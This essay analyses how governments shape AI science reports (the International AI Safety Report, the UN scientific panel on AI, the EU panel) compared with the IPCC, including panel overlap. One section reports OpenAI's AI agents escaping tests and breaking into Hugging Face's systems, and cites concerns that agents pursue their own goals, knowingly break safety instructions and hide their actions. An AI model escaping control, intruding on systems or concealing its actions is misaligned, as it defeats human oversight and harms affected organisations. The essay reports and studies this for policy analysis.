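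Berlin was not typical. Katharine Mach and colleagues compared drafts with final texts in 2016 and found that government review and approval usually lengthened summaries, by between 17% and 53%. Summaries shrank where a subject was politically sensitive and governments couldn't agree. In the one summary they followed through every stage, its authors made most changes before the approval meeting, in response to written comments. Mach and some of her co-authors had helped produce that summary, so they had some reason to think well of the process, but others can check the word counts.

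Approval is supposed to give governments a stake in the findings. In October 2018 they approved a summary on the effects of 1.5°C of global warming. Two months later, at the climate talks in Katowice, the United States, Russia, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait refused to let the conference "welcome" the same report, so approving the text had evidently not committed them to much. But in 2021 the governments meeting in Glasgow used one of the report's main figures in their joint decision, which stated that limiting warming to 1.5°C requires cutting carbon dioxide emissions by 45% from 2010 levels by 2030. No delegation could plausibly say that it had never accepted the figure, although the decision didn't oblige any particular country to make the cut.

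Approval takes a long time. The meeting in Interlaken that approved the IPCC's latest synthesis report in March 2023 lasted a week, two days longer than planned. Overruns favour rich countries, which can afford to change flights and send enough people to negotiate through the night. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, approval has become harder as climate change has become more politicised.

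The delay would matter more for AI than for climate change. If governments had ordered an AI report in 2020 on the IPCC's schedule, they would have agreed on its outline before ChatGPT existed and received the finished report around now.

### Nominees who comment but can't block

The International AI Safety Report came out of Britain's November 2023 summit at Bletchley Park. The British government asked Yoshua Bengio to chair it. An interim version appeared in May 2024 and the first full report in January 2025, according to the UK Government. The second followed in February 2026.

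For the 2026 edition, 29 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD each nominated one member of an advisory panel. Some nominees are close to government (Canada's is its chief science adviser), while others, such as Brazil's, are professors. Bengio and colleagues state that the nominees "provided technical feedback only" and that the experts writing the report had full discretion over its content.

The nominees also have the task of sharing and promoting the findings in their own countries, according to the UK Government's *International AI Safety Report*. This link is weaker than the one Gehring and Krapohl saw in medicines regulation, because a professor who comments on a draft has less access to a minister than a regulator does, and no vote follows.

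Governments don't approve the text of the International AI Safety Report, so they can't delete paragraphs they find awkward, but negotiators also can't later hold them to its findings. *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, from the Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report, confirms that Britain commissioned the report and houses its secretariat in the AI Security Institute. The institute has no power to regulate, so it has less at stake in the findings than the EU's AI Office has in its own panel's advice. But the report depends heavily on Britain. A future British government could stop paying for it, and no other country has a duty to take it over.

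### How governments shaped the UN panel without editing it

The General Assembly created the UN panel by consensus in August 2025. The Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) sets three-year terms for members, who serve in a personal capacity, and allows no more than two to share a nationality or an employer. According to the United Nations, more than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied. The Secretary-General recommended 40 of them, from 37 countries.

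The consensus broke down in February 2026, when the Assembly appointed the members. The United States demanded a recorded vote and called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. The list passed by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to the Russian nominee, who it said had close links with state institutions, including a leading state-owned bank (United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*).

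The size of the majority is a poor guide to the panel's likely influence on AI companies. In its preliminary report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) puts the American share of computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers at 75%. The US government, which tried hardest to stop the panel, is therefore the government best placed to act on its findings.

Governments also influence the panel by limiting its subject. The resolution confines it to non-military AI, so the preliminary report leaves out autonomous weapons. The panel also treats the malicious use of chemical and biological technologies as outside its mandate where it concerns the military. Someone who checked only for deletions, as critics of the Berlin meeting did, would miss this influence because the members never wrote the material in the first place.

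The Assembly can also reconsider the panel's terms of reference during a review of UN digital policy due in 2027, the same year as the panel's first full report. Members who want the panel to survive have a reason to avoid angering too many governments just before the review. There is no sign yet that this incentive has affected what they write.

Governments left other matters to the panel, partly because they couldn't agree. Developing countries wanted a way for governments to guide the panel's administration, but richer countries strongly opposed it, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. The resolution was vague and set no rules for how the panel should draft its reports or settle disputes. At the IPCC, all member governments decide such rules together.

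Before the panel first met, Britain urged its members to agree on and publish procedures for handling evidence and differences of opinion. In June the EU was still asking how the panel resolved scientific disagreements and managed conflicts of interest. Conflicts of interest are a particular concern because four of the 40 members have their main job at a large American technology company. The EU's rules for its own scientific panel would probably have excluded at least some of them.

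Governments didn't want to entrust the secretariat to the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies alone, so the resolution called for support from across the UN system. That office now coordinates the secretariat anyway, with staff from bodies such as UNESCO. The United Nations insists that the secretariat doesn't direct the scientific work and that nobody at the UN reviews or approves the findings. The three people who helped with editing and drafting come from the United Nations University and answer to the panel on content. This protects the panel better than the EU arrangement, in which AI Office staff help run the secretariat, but it works only if panel members have time to check the drafts closely.

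### A preliminary report in four months

The members first met on 3 March 2026 and published their preliminary report on 1 July, in time for a meeting of governments in Geneva. They split into seven working groups, met online more than 60 times and spent three days together in Madrid. Volunteers from each group formed a small editorial team to deal with urgent decisions.

The report covers jobs, languages, children and human rights as well as catastrophic risk. It names several questions that science can't yet answer with confidence, such as how much AI makes biological attacks easier and whether existing rules on AI work in practice. Most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models, so they depend on reports like this one.

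The pressure to compromise remained even without governments in the drafting. Maria Ressa, the Filipino journalist who co-chairs the panel with Bengio, told the General Assembly in June that differences between nations had not been the hardest part, but that 40 people who must agree "build toward the center". Ressa said governments should therefore read the report as "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling" (UN Transcripts' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026)).

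That remark assumes that compromise always makes a text milder, but it can also make one more alarming, if members who doubt the catastrophic scenarios accept a paragraph about them in return for one on inequality. Under the panel's disclaimer, no member has to endorse every point, and the members' agreement is "broad, but not unilateral" (presumably "unanimous" was meant). Readers can't tell which points had everyone's support, and a few dissenting notes would have helped.

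### The brief on OpenAI's agents

The UN panel can also publish short thematic briefs between annual reports. The first, released on 21 September 2026, covered the AI agents that had escaped from OpenAI's tests and broken into Hugging Face's systems that summer. The brief drew on the two companies' disclosures, an investigation by the evaluation group METR, and wider research.

The panel concluded that stopping these agents did not guarantee that people could control more capable ones. Basic security failures were the most obvious lesson, but the panel was more concerned that current training methods can lead agents to pursue goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they are doing (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026)). It gave no probability for a severe loss of control.

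In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) object that the panel treats a company's failure as a technical problem with its product. Virginia Dignum sat on the UN advisory body that proposed the panel. They point to wording such as "agent activity caused Artifactory to fail", which makes the software seem at fault and leaves out the people who built and ran it. They also think the panel gave too little weight to making companies pay for the damage.

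The two explanations are compatible, because OpenAI can be at fault for a weak test environment while its training methods also produce agents that look for ways out. The panel acknowledged this when it attributed the agents' behaviour to "deliberate corporate choices" about training and access. Liability gives a company a reason to prevent the next escape, but engineers still have to know what went wrong. The critics have a better point about emphasis, since the panel mentioned liability and then listed the difficulties, such as proving causation. Officials from justice ministries could have improved this part of the draft.

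Governments had no formal chance to comment on the brief. It came out as an "advance unedited version" about two months after OpenAI disclosed the breach, and briefs go through less scientific scrutiny than the annual reports. A round of government comments might have taken longer than the drafting. It might also have brought pressure to protect a national champion, since the brief names an American company.

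### Has anyone acted on these reports?

Two days after the UN panel published its brief, Bengio spoke to the UN Security Council alongside the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face. France had called the meeting, the Council's first specifically on the safety of increasingly capable AI. The meeting gave the findings a prominent audience, but the brief probably didn't cause it. The panel had timed its release for the week when world leaders gather in New York.

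Bengio, the panel's co-chair, used the occasion to call for licensing of the most advanced AI (Stanciuc (2026), in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*). The panel itself can't recommend this, because its mandate is to be relevant to policy without prescribing it. The brief therefore describes methods from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity as options. An ambassador who heard Bengio could easily have thought the panel was recommending licensing. Some governments would like more advice of this kind. In June the developing countries' bloc asked whether the first report would contain "concrete and actionable recommendations".

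The UN's September brief came too late to prompt the EU AI Office's first requests to companies, but it could have influenced the later ones, in which the Office asked about models that are becoming harder to monitor. The brief included this concern 18 days before the EU's scientific panel discussed it. However, many researchers had also raised it, and the Commission has not named the brief as a source.

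The Safety Report's use in policymaking is easier to trace. The experts who advised California's governor on AI in 2025 quoted its argument about acting before the evidence is complete. Legislators then drew on the experts' recommendations in writing a law on advanced AI models, which the state passed that September. But the quotation shows only that the experts found the argument useful, and they might have recommended the same measures without it.

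It is hard to find a regulator that has cited either UN document as its reason for a decision. A few months is too soon to expect such a decision, and a citation in a national agency's working papers could go unnoticed. For comparison, the Glasgow decision that used the 45% figure from the IPCC's report on 1.5°C came three years after the report.

The climate record suggests that government approval helps most when countries are negotiating with one another and need a figure that none of them can later reject. Most decisions about AI models don't yet involve such negotiations. The AI Office can question OpenAI without Brazil's agreement on the facts, but it needs those facts soon. Written comments from governments, with a short deadline and no veto, would suit AI better than a meeting where governments approve every line. The IPCC already publishes the comments it receives on drafts and the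 authors' replies. If the AI bodies did the same, outsiders could see which governments had asked for which changes and whether the scientists had made them.

### When the same people sit on several panels

Bengio chairs the Safety Report, co-chairs the UN panel and belongs to the EU's scientific panel. When Britain commissioned the Safety Report, he was also on the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, which is separate from the UN panel. Hoda Heidari, another member of the UN panel, helped write the interim Safety Report. Mila, the Quebec research institute that Bengio founded, says that several people from its community contributed to the UN panel's preliminary report.

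There are good reasons for the same experts to serve on several panels. Few people know the field well enough, and someone who has already reviewed the evidence for one body can save the next one months of work. The UN panel could hardly have finished in four months if every member had started from nothing. A member of several panels can also tell European officials what governments elsewhere are worried about. Haas would expect experts to gain influence in this way.

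The cost is that agreement between the bodies proves less. Suppose, as an invented example, that two panels each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time, and that "yes" and "no" are equally likely beforehand. If they work independently and both say yes, the probability that yes is right is

0.8² / (0.8² + 0.2²) = 0.64 / 0.68 ≈ 94%.

If the second panel always copies the first, its agreement leaves the probability at 80%. If it copies half the time and works independently otherwise, the probability rises to about 86%. A minister who hears the same warning from three panels may think the case is three times as strong, even though most of the support comes from one review of the evidence.

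The published texts show some of this dependence. The UN panel's preliminary report cites an update to the Safety Report and the Scientific Advisory Board's brief on AI deception. It also uses the Safety Report's term "evidence dilemma". This is normal scientific practice, but a reader who treated the three documents as separate confirmations would count some evidence twice.

The effect of overlapping membership shouldn't be exaggerated, though. Bengio has one of 40 seats at the UN and one of 60 in the EU, and the other members can object. But a chair probably has more influence on a text than other members do, so it would help to have different people lead each body. That would also limit the damage if one person lost the public's trust.

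The larger problem is that every panel relies on much the same sources, which new chairs would not change. For the escape of OpenAI's agents, these were the two companies' disclosures and METR's investigation. If OpenAI left something out and METR didn't find it, three panels with no members in common could all have missed it. The UN panel and the writers of the Safety Report have no legal power to demand any missing records, but the European Commission does. If the Commission lets outside scientists see OpenAI's answers, they could use them to test the other bodies' conclusions better than they could by reviewing the published evidence again.
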